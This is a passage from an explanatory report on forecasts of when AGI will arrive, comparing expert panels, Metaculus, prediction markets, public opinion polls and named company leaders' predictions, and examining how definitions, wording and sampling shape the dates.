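| By the year | Chance, if the panel accepts AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

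Other answers from Wave 8 help explain why these dates are so much later than those of Todd or the AI Futures Project. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run pace. A model measured before the survey closed had already reached 3.1 hours. But the median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take two and a half to three years. These medians come from separate questions, so few individuals may have held both views, but the experts as a group seem to have expected the trend to hold for some months and then slow sharply.

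They also expected AGI to arrive about twenty years after AI could do eight-hour software tasks. Superforecasters expected AI to do those tasks by 2028, with AGI following after a gap nearly as long. Both groups therefore disagree with the case for AGI by 2031 about how long the trend will last and how much work remains once agents can do a day's programming.

Wave 8 was also the first to repeat a question from Wave 1, on how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Panellists used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Asking the same people twice also made it possible to measure individual changes, which the averages don't show: 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than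 one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI result defines the event differently from the full definition, as the first year in which a system on the market beats the best people at nearly all non-physical work. This is stricter than the full definition's 90th-percentile standard, but it would also allow a system that fails badly in a few occupations, which the full definition rules out. The footnote also omits the cost limit and the panel's vote. It is probably a loose summary of the question, but quoting 2050 with the footnote's definition attaches the date to a different event.

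The next two waves covered AI's risks and then its benefits, and both asked what would follow from slow or rapid progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert in Wave 10, which ended on 7 July, expected rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid. Neither wave produced a new AGI date, so the panel's date of 2050 predates GPT-6 Astra, the Navier–Stokes solution and METR's report on Anthropic.

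### Forecasting a vote

LEAP's AGI date is a forecast of what panellists will agree on in a vote. This lets the institute score answers about events that nobody can measure directly, but it makes the answers harder to interpret, as a dispute over Wave 1 showed.

In that wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Murphy and his co-authors first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario, but they had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the survey, noticed the mismatch, and the blogger titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

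An expected vote share is different from a probability. For example, a pollster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be almost certain that he will win. Similarly, an expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it if it doesn't. On average, she expects 36% of the panel to choose it (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20). Since the institute scores this question by squared error, 36% is also her best answer.

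By the same reasoning, the published 23% is compatible with very different beliefs about how likely rapid progress is. An expert with those expectations about the panel who answers 23% must think rapid progress is only 4% likely. If she instead expects 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress and 5% to see it where there was none, the same answer implies that she thinks it is 33% likely. Many panellists probably skipped this arithmetic and gave their own probability of rapid progress. The question ran to three and a half pages, and David Mathers, a superforecaster who answered it, later said he had misread it.

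The institute corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question by saying that without a vote, people in 2030 might disagree about which scenario had come true, and nobody could score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that the problem did not greatly affect its five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts this, but considers the question one of the most important in the survey because few of the other 17 cover AI progress in general. The suggested remedy is to ask people directly for their own probability, then add a question about the panel that the institute can score. This would make the survey longer but solve most of the problem.

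Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panellists only had to choose the closest match, so someone who expected less could still choose "slow". But the scenarios combine abilities that have advanced at different rates. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. AI has already gone well beyond that in mathematics, while robots still fail at most household tasks.

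The institute's short summaries have caused trouble more than once. Good Judgment, the company through which LEAP found its superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a blog post on Wave 5 had lost the nuance of the full report. The post was about when AI would overtake superforecasters, so Good Judgment had a stake in the answer.

The AGI question in Wave 8 is better than the one in Wave 1 because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, but it still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks her colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2050. Such a delay seems quite possible, since experts disagreed about GPT-6 Astra, a system they could all try. The institute has committed to running LEAP for at least three years, so it may never hold the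 vote its panellists were predicting.

### Metaculus and its checklist

Metaculus tries to avoid arguments over the word "AGI" by using a checklist. Its main question asks when somebody will publicly announce a single AI system that can do four things:

- pass a long adversarial Turing test, in which questioners try to expose it as a machine;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a model car from instructions;
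- answer difficult questions across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind that companies set in job interviews.

On Metaculus, each forecaster assigns probabilities to possible dates for the arrival of AGI. The platform combines these forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. The headline date is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, according to the combined forecast. About 1,800 people have taken part. They can change their forecasts at any time, and each change moves the combined date slightly.

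The date has moved a long way since 2020, as figures from 80,000 Hours and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* show. (The 2026 in that title refers to an easier Metaculus question.)

| When forecasters gave the date | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 |
| Mid-2022 | Mid-2057 |
| July 2023 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | About 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |

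A copy of the Metaculus page on Longterm Wiki, made by early April 2026, gives a forecast of August 2032 for AGI. Like LEAP's, this forecast predates this year's most striking results.

Nearly all of the change came between 2020 and the summer of 2023. Over the next two and a half years, companies introduced reasoning models and coding agents, yet the date moved one or two years later. The robot requirement is a likely reason, because language models have improved far more quickly than robots. Assembling the model car may now be the hardest item on the list, and progress in mathematics or programming does not help with it. If so, the Metaculus date has increasingly become a forecast about robotics, and someone whose definition of AGI excludes physical work should expect AGI earlier than the Metaculus median.

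People also join and leave Metaculus freely, so a change in its median AGI date may reflect a change in who is forecasting. 80,000 Hours suspects that the AGI question attracts people unusually interested in AI. A rush of new users after ChatGPT could have made the median earlier even if no existing user had revised a forecast. LEAP can check for this by comparing the same people's answers over time.

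De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to other kinds of question. The date of AGI is an extreme case of such a question, because neither people nor machines have had many similar forecasts to learn from.

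### Betting on a distant date

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and sells for 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 30%. Traders lose money when they are wrong, which should discourage careless forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that these markets grew from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026.

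Prices for distant events are much less reliable, because a bet ties up money until the contract pays out. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI exists by the end of 2031 and sells for 10 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 2% can bet against it by paying 90 cents for a 98% chance of a dollar in five years, an expected gain of about 9%. A savings account at 4% a year would earn her 22% over the same period with no risk, so she leaves her money in the bank and the price stays at 10 cents. She would take the bet if the deadline were a month away, but over five years it beats the savings account only if the contract's price is above 19 cents.

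Traders' money is tied up until a contract resolves, which can keep a small probability overpriced. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money it holds, but it can't do much about how traders value their winnings. Someone who expects AGI to make everybody rich, or to end in catastrophe, has little use for an extra dollar in a world with AGI, so she'll pay less for a contract on its arrival than the probability she actually assigns would suggest. This pushes the price down, and a reader who sees only the price can't tell how much each effect contributes.

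A market also needs resolution criteria that a judge can apply when money is at stake. Alexander complains that people on prediction markets, and on Metaculus, constantly exploit the fine print. Even a contract that pays out if a named company announces that it has built AGI could be disputed. In September, OpenAI's president said that he personally thought "we're there", but avoided the question of whether the company was formally declaring AGI, so traders on both sides could have claimed to have won. However well it was worded, such a contract would measure a company's willingness to make an announcement, which may depend more on legal considerations than on what its models can do.

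### Four months of argument in 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether forecasters who disagreed would move closer together after discussing their reasons at length. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts worked in teams on questions about catastrophic risks, including several about the arrival of AGI. The rules encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

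The two groups still finished far apart. They disagreed on most subjects, but most of all on AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on timelines with the institute, gives these medians:

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 75% | 85% |
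| AGI by 2070, asked after the tournament | 13% | 25% |

Only 23 or 24 experts gave a date for advanced AI, and nine of them specialised in AI. The questions used three different resolution criteria. "Advanced AI" meant passing a checklist like the one on Metaculus. The tournament's list replaced the robot task with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which a system had to learn within 100 hours of play, though 80,000 Hours treats the two lists as the same. The second question depended solely on the judgment of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the follow-up survey, AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the economy.

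These differences mattered more than the difference between the groups. The median superforecaster expected a system to pass the checklist by 2060, but gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under the stricter definition. The later survey included more superforecasters and offered no reward for accuracy, but neither is likely to explain so large a gap.

The teams' written summaries suggest why forecasters still disagreed after debating. One team thought the main difference was between people who projected from very recent trends and people who took the long view. Those who followed recent trends pointed to impressive new language models and milestones reached earlier than expected. Those who took the long view replied that the field of AI was about 75 years old and that optimists had been wrong about it many times. Forecasters also disagreed about whether larger models would be enough to reach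 AGI or a fundamental breakthrough would be needed.

Forecasters on either side could accept every fact the other side offered, including that language models had improved very fast and that earlier bursts of enthusiasm had ended in disappointment. They disagreed about which of these facts was the better guide to the next few decades, and nothing that happened during the four months could settle that. Some forecasters gave weight to Ajeya Cotra's opinions or the Metaculus median. This also limited what the discussion could add, because those forecasts came from people looking at much the same evidence.

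The tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By LEAP's Wave 8, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The definitions and many of the participants had changed, so these dates can't be compared with the tournament's forecasts to measure how much anyone's view shifted. But on a question LEAP repeated, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as experts did over nine months. Todd finds that superforecasters had been among those who most underestimated recent progress, so they had more to correct. New AI systems seem to have narrowed the gap between the two groups more than the tournament's four months of discussion did.

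## Polls of the public and of particular groups

LEAP surveys about 1,400 members of the American public as well as experts, but most evidence of what the public expects comes from ordinary opinion polls. A pollster asks one or two thousand people a question and treats their answers as representative of the whole country. This works well for voting intentions and personal habits but much less well for AGI, because many respondents have no settled idea of what the term means.

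### How pollsters survey a country

The safest way to choose respondents is to pick them at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses. That is slow and expensive, so many firms use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adult citizens from its own panel between 31 March and 2 April.

An opt-in panel never matches the country exactly, so the pollster weights the answers, as LEAP does. If people without a degree are 60% of adults but only 50% of the sample, each of them counts as 1.2 people and each graduate as 0.8. YouGov weighted its sample by age, race, education, past votes and several other characteristics. Its weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so the respondent with the highest weight counted almost 100 times as much as the one with the lowest.

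The margin of error, m, depends on the size of the sample and on how uneven the weights are:

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 + s²)

Here p is the share who gave an answer, n is the number of respondents, and s is the standard deviation of the weights, which average 1. For an answer given by half of 1,099 people, the margin of error before adjusting for the weights is 3.0 percentage points. YouGov's weights had a standard deviation of 0.809, which raises the margin to the 3.8 points YouGov published. After weighting, the 1,099 respondents are about as informative as a random sample of 660.

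If chance were the only source of error, about 95% of repeated YouGov polls would give a result within 3.8 points of the true figure. This margin of error doesn't account for panel members who differ from other people in ways the weights miss, or for respondents who don't understand the question.

The second problem is serious for AGI. In March, 53% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that chatbots were the most common answer when people named the technology that first comes to mind when they think of AI, but 8% named robots and science fiction, and 4% named the internet or technology in general. People who think of such different things when they hear "AI" are unlikely to agree on what "AGI" means.

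### Polls that asked for a date

Pollsters seldom ask the public when AGI will arrive. Gallup (2026), for example, asks whether AI does particular tasks better or worse than people. Four surveys did ask about dates, but they handled the definition of AGI differently.

The oldest of these polls is from June 2018, when the Center for the Governance of AI had YouGov survey 2,000 American adults (*High-level machine intelligence*, 2019). Respondents read that high-level machine intelligence exists when machines can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human", then gave the probability that someone would build it within 10, 20 and 50 years.

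In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, asked Americans about three terms without defining them. Its *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* explains that the researchers wanted a baseline of what people understand by the terms.

The other two surveys date from 2025. Public First asked Americans about AGI in *What does the public think about AI?* (2025). Between 29 September and 5 October, the firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults "When do you think the following will be developed?", with answers ranging from "Already exists" to "Never" and an option for "Not sure". The results appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

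| Survey | Event | Definition supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for the Governance of AI, 2018 | High-level machine intelligence | Yes | 50% chance by 2026 |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | AGI | No | Median of 2 years |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Human-level AI | No | Median of 5 years |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Superintelligence | No | Median of 5 years |
| Public First, 2025 | AGI | Not stated | Just over 21% expect it before the end of the decade |
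| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Expert-level AI | Yes | 49% expect it within 2 years |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Superhuman AI | Yes | 49% expect it within 5 years |

The Sentience Institute's results are hard to take literally. Researchers usually treat AGI and human-level AI as roughly the same thing, and superintelligence as far beyond both. The public expected AGI three years before human-level AI, and human-level AI at the same time as superintelligence. Respondents were probably guessing what the terms meant from their wording, since "general" sounds less demanding than "human-level".

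In the two 2025 surveys, more than twice as many people expected expert-level AI by autumn 2027 as expected AGI by the end of the decade, although the second deadline is at least two years later. The wording probably explains much of the gap, though some of it may come from the surveys' different samples. The text shown to respondents in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) described systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", and added that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were actively working on them. A person who has never thought about the subject might reasonably conclude that such companies will succeed soon.

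Respondents read in the text on superhuman AI that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but Bryson Gillette found that few respondents expected such a quick transition.

The Future of Life Institute also has an interest in the result, because it campaigns for limits on advanced AI and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. The published margin of error, ±2.2 points, is the figure for a simple random sample of 2,000, with no allowance for weighting. CBS News (2026) reported ±2.7 points for a slightly larger poll.

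### The same public, asked about particular jobs

In its spring survey, YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, both now and "a decade from now". The survey didn't mention AGI. The table shows the share who thought AI was or would be at least as good as the professionals.

| Work | Now | A decade from now |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
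| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% |
| Judging court cases | 20% | 26% |

Judging by these answers, the public expects ten more years of AI development to change very little, with driving the main exception. That is difficult to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which 49% had expected expert-level AI within two years. That poll's definition of expert-level AI included managing corporate strategy and carrying out multi-year business plans without help, so anyone who expects AI that meets the whole definition must also expect AI that can run a business as well as a professional. In the answers above, only 33% expected that by 2036.

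The polls took place only six months apart, so opinion is unlikely to have moved that far. People seem to give earlier dates when they respond to a general description than when they think about a particular job. This may also be why AI researchers gave earlier dates when AI Impacts asked them about "tasks" than when it asked about "occupations".

Small changes in wording matter even for questions about the present. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* describes a July poll of 1,110 adult citizens in which 33% said AI could already think better than the average person and 29% said it was worse. About seven weeks earlier, YouGov (2026) had reported that only 21% of adults under 45 and 14% of older adults said AI was better than "humans" at reasoning and thinking. "The average person" is a lower standard than "humans", which may bring experts to mind.

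Some answers reflect respondents' politics more than their views of AI. In the July poll, 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden. Asked whether AI is smarter than members of each party, Democrats were much more likely to say yes about Republicans than about Democrats, and Republicans did the reverse.

### What the public can and can't tell forecasters

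YouGov has twice asked, in the same words, how likely people think it is that AI will "eventually become more intelligent than people".

| Answer | March 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It already is | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 22% | 24% |
| Not very likely | 15% | 13% |
| Not likely at all | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 17% | 19% |

The first three answers add up to 60% in the survey by YouGov (2025) and 54% a year later. The fall is only just larger than chance would explain, but there is no sign of a rise. Over the same period, AI agents became able to complete much longer tasks, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Public opinion on this question evidently doesn't follow the technical evidence closely. The answers also don't show whether people expect superior machines by a particular date, because the word "eventually" means that somebody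 who expects them in 2090 should choose "very likely".

The public does have good information about its own experience. In both surveys, 2% of respondents said that they had lost a job, or had their hours or salary cut, because AI took over some of their work. The share who had a friend in that position rose from 3% to 6%. These answers are some evidence of how far AI had spread through the economy by spring 2026, but little evidence of whether a laboratory will have AGI by 2031, because a system can exist for years before it affects most people's work.

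Public opinion could also affect when AGI is built, through politics. In the 2026 survey, 75% wanted more regulation of AI, up from 71% a year before. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. The Sentience Institute argues that people who expect AGI within five years will be more willing to support legislation. Forecasters could therefore use these polls to help estimate the chance of a long, deliberate slowdown, even if they give no weight to the public's predictions of when AGI will arrive.

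### AI safety leaders and foreign-policy experts

Polls of selected groups avoid some of these problems, since the respondents know the subject. The difficulty is to say whom they represent.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed its attendees. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. It defines AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. As in ESPAI, respondents were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

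For the main question, attendees gave the year in which they saw "a 50% chance we will have developed AGI". The median answer was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range from 2027 to 2045. The year was 2030 or earlier in 22% of answers and 2035 or earlier in 73%. An optional question about the year for a 25% chance drew 48 answers, with a median of 2030.

The summit's definition includes physical work, which several attendees said had made their answers later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. The summit's forecast of 2033 is therefore more aggressive than it would be under a definition limited to desk work. The definition is still easier to meet than full automation of labour, because it leaves out almost a tenth of roles.

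The survey results reflect the views of the attendees who shared their answers, and perhaps of the circle from which the organisers invited them. They can't be generalised to AI researchers, or even to everyone who works on AI safety. One critic who commented on the results guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another commenter listed groups with different outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. The most important point about dates came from the blogger titotal, who pointed out that someone who thinks AGI is very far away has less reason to make a career of AI safety, and so is less likely to become one of its leaders.

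The survey slightly supports this. Attendees who gave earlier dates tended to give a higher chance of extinction or permanent loss of control; the correlation between date and risk was −0.25. If the same pattern holds outside the summit, a field that attracts people worried about the risk will also attract people who give early dates. A correlation that weak would have only a modest effect by itself.

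*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 30 July, reports a larger survey of foreign-policy experts about the world in 2035. It contains no date for AGI. The experts split almost evenly over who will be able to build frontier AI, with 46% expecting a few actors and 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups.

The Council attributes the split to two views of the technology. One group expects progress to keep requiring enormous amounts of data and compute, so few can afford it, while the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier AI cheap. Either view is compatible with AGI in 2029 or in 2050. The respondents are a good source on what foreign-policy specialists fear and expect from governments. They largely agreed on this, with only 5% thinking domestic institutions would keep up with AI.

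### When respondents choose themselves

Some polls, such as a show of hands at a conference or a website vote open to any reader, don't select their respondents. The result describes only the people who voted, and most people with no interest in AGI won't have voted.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University has used a more careful version, in which it invites many experts and reports whoever replies. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* found that 45% thought a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved was likely, and 49% thought it unlikely. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, the Center itself calls the exercise "non-scientific". The near-even split therefore can't show that experts in general are evenly divided. (Scientists might also take years to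 agree that an existing system was AGI.)

Self-selection can distort a result badly even when nobody intends it. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 expect AGI soon, and 30% of them answer a poll, compared with 10% of the other 800. The pollster receives 60 answers from people who expect AGI soon and 80 from people who don't, and publishes a figure of 43% (60 out of 140), although the true share is 20%.

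Polling a million people at the same response rates would still give 43%, but with a tiny margin of error. Weighting by age or education wouldn't correct the bias either if the keener people were three times as likely to answer at every age and level of education.

A low response rate does not by itself bias a poll. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had a response rate of 7.9%, about half that of the 2023 ESPAI. Its results would still have been right on average if people had been equally likely to respond whatever their opinions.

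The calculation also works in reverse. If a share s of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it were r times as likely as others to take part, the true share is s / (s + r(1 − s)). Suppose people working on AI risk who saw an even chance of AGI by 2035 were three times as likely as the rest of the field to appear in the summit's results. The 73% would then correspond to 47% of the wider group. The 22% who saw an even chance by 2030 are part of that 73%, so their share would shrink in the same proportion, to 14%. Nobody knows the real ratio, but a threefold difference would move the median from 2033 to about 2036.

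## Forecasts by company leaders and other named people

Newspapers most often quote forecasts made outside surveys. For example, the head of an AI company says something about AGI in an interview, a reporter writes it up, other outlets rewrite or translate the report, and eventually somebody enters a year in a list of predictions. The speaker's hedges and definition of AGI can be lost at any of these steps.

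Within days of Demis Hassabis's October interview with The Wall Street Journal, accounts differed on how certain his forecast was. Kanchwala quotes him as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", and reports without quotation marks that he now expects AGI in two to three years. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, says AGI "may" appear in that time. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, puts the range in quotation marks and says AGI will fully arrive within it.

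A useful record of a named person's forecast includes the exact words, the date, what the speaker means by AGI, any probability or hedge, any condition, and what the speaker said before and afterwards. It should also convert relative dates such as "in three years" into calendar years.

### Keeping a record of Hassabis's forecasts

Transcription errors can distort a forecast. Hassabis spoke at Stanford's business school in May, and McDowell (2026) published a software-generated transcript in which Hassabis expects AGI in "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". Someone compiling forecasts could mistakenly record this as 20 to 30 years, but he almost certainly said "2030". A few days later, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as a possibility.

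The date of the talk is also easy to get wrong. The transcript appeared on 18 June, but The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) dates the talk to 22 May. A Chinese report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), dates it to June and gives the forecast as three to five years, with an error of no more than one year. In May 2026, "2030 plus or minus a year" already meant roughly three to five years, so adding another year of error counts the margin twice and widens the range to two to six years.

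Hassabis's definition of AGI has been much steadier. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him in February as saying, "My definition of AGI has never changed." He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him stressing that he means "all" of them.

Reports of forecasts omit the probability more often than any other detail. In a 2025 interview for WIRED's The Big Interview, Hassabis gave a "maybe 50% chance" of AGI in the next five to ten years. Accounts of the October interview include no probability for his forecast of two to three years, although a 50% chance of AGI in that time would be a very different forecast from a 90% chance. He doesn't seem to have attached a condition either, but in April he called compute the biggest bottleneck, so a chip shortage would presumably push his date back.

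Bove (2023) also reported a remark by Hassabis, in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*. In a July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away".

| Date | Forecast | Probability or hedge | Calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | "Could be" | By 2033 | Bove |
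| 2025 | 5 to 10 years | "Maybe 50% chance" | 2030 to 2035 | The Big Interview |
| February 2026 | After 2030 | Highly likely | 2031 or later | The Asia Business Daily |
| April 2026 | Within 5 years | Very likely | By spring 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | "Maybe" | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| July 2026 | A few short years | "Probably" | Not stated | Hassabis |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | None reported | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

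Hassabis's October change is smaller than it sounds. Going from "three to five years" to "two to three" cuts the middle of the range by 18 months, from four years to two and a half. 程 dates the earlier range to the start of 2026. If Hassabis gave it in February, eight of those 18 months had passed by October, and the middle of his range moved only ten months earlier, from February 2030 to April 2029. Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures. If in February he expected AGI after 2030, his forecast has moved further.

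### The Einstein test

In February Hassabis also proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The October accounts by 程 and InternetUA describe a different test, in which the knowledge stops at 1901 and the system has to reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers, including those on special relativity and the photoelectric effect. The 1911 test would let a system build on some of the ideas behind general relativity that Einstein had already published, while the 1901 test requires several separate discoveries without that help.

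Reports also differ on whether a system that fails the test could still be AGI. According to The Asia Business Daily, Hassabis said of a system that passed, "that would be AGI", which makes passing sufficient for AGI but not necessary. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* adds that a system that fails is only a sophisticated pattern matcher, which makes passing necessary as well.

Almost no human could pass the test, and a system could outperform professionals in every desk job and still fail it. If Hassabis requires a pass, he is predicting something much harder than LEAP's AGI, and he disagrees with the panel even more than the gap between 2029 and 2050 suggests. If he doesn't, his forecast is about something closer to what other people mean by AGI.

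Running the test is unlikely to settle the question soon. Far less text survives from before 1911 than companies now use to train a model, so a system might fail for lack of data. The testers would also have to avoid giving hints, which is difficult because they know the answer and choose the problem.

### What other named people have said

The next table compares forecasts from 2023 with later ones by the same people. Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all run large AI companies or laboratories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun. Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI and now runs a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence.

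Most of the statements come from the speakers' own writing or recorded remarks. Amodei's are from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Altman's are from a speech in New Delhi and *Governance of superintelligence*, an OpenAI post he co-wrote. Musk spoke at xAI's launch event and later at Davos. Hinton wrote on Twitter in 2023 and spoke at a conference in Las Vegas in 2025. Bengio testified to the US Senate and then gave an interview to The Wall Street Journal. Sutskever co-wrote OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* and later talked to Patel.

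| Person | Forecast in 2023 | Later forecast | Event in the later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | May: by 2033, perhaps much sooner | October 2026: late 2028 to late 2029 | AI with all human cognitive abilities |
| Amodei | August: possibly 2025 or 2026 | January 2026: possibly 2027 or early 2028, possibly much later | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields |
| Altman | May: conceivably by 2033 | February 2026: possibly 2028 | Early versions of "true superintelligence" |
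| Musk | July: 2028 or 2029 | January 2026: possibly by the end of 2026, and by 2027 at the latest | AI smarter than any person |
| Hinton | May: 2028 to 2043 | August 2025: 2030 to 2045 | AGI |
| Bengio | July: a few years or decades | October 2025: 2030 to 2035 very plausible, 2028 possible | Major risks from AI |
| Sutskever | July: possibly this decade | November 2025: 2030 to 2045 | AI that learns as well as a person, then surpasses people |

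The later forecasts from Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever date from 2025, before this year's results in mathematics and AI research, so they are poor evidence of what the three think now. Hinton said "5 to 20 years" both times, so his second range of dates starts and ends two years after his first. Sutskever also moved his dates later, although he too has a company to fund.

Amodei's date seems to have slipped by more than a year because he changed the event he was forecasting. In 2023 he was talking about a model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, a far lower standard than a Nobel laureate. His more recent forecasts are consistent with each other. In January 2025, according to Kanchwala, he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years, which also means 2027 or early 2028.

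*AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, lists nine predictions. One reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI. The other eight are much more specific. For example, one is that an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after working for customers for a month, without an upgrade to its model.

The report grades its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its grading can be generous. In 2023 it predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models. The next year it broadened the wording to "acquires or builds" and recorded a hit. Without a definition of AGI, a prediction of "AGI 2027" could be graded a hit because OpenAI's president thinks AGI is already here, or a miss because no system scores 100% on Hendrycks's test.

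Marcus predicted the opposite at the turn of the year: "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)". He doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. He and Benaich could both be right by their own definitions.

A forecast that includes a definition can still mislead people who know only its title. *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, became known as a prediction for 2027. JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting* quotes the authors' later note that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely year and still expect to wait until 2030.

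### Inside knowledge and interests

Company leaders' forecasts are worth considering because, like their researchers, they see new models and experimental results long before outsiders do. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic index on which Claude led 26% of measured model research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, could follow that rise as it happened, before the company published it to outsiders.

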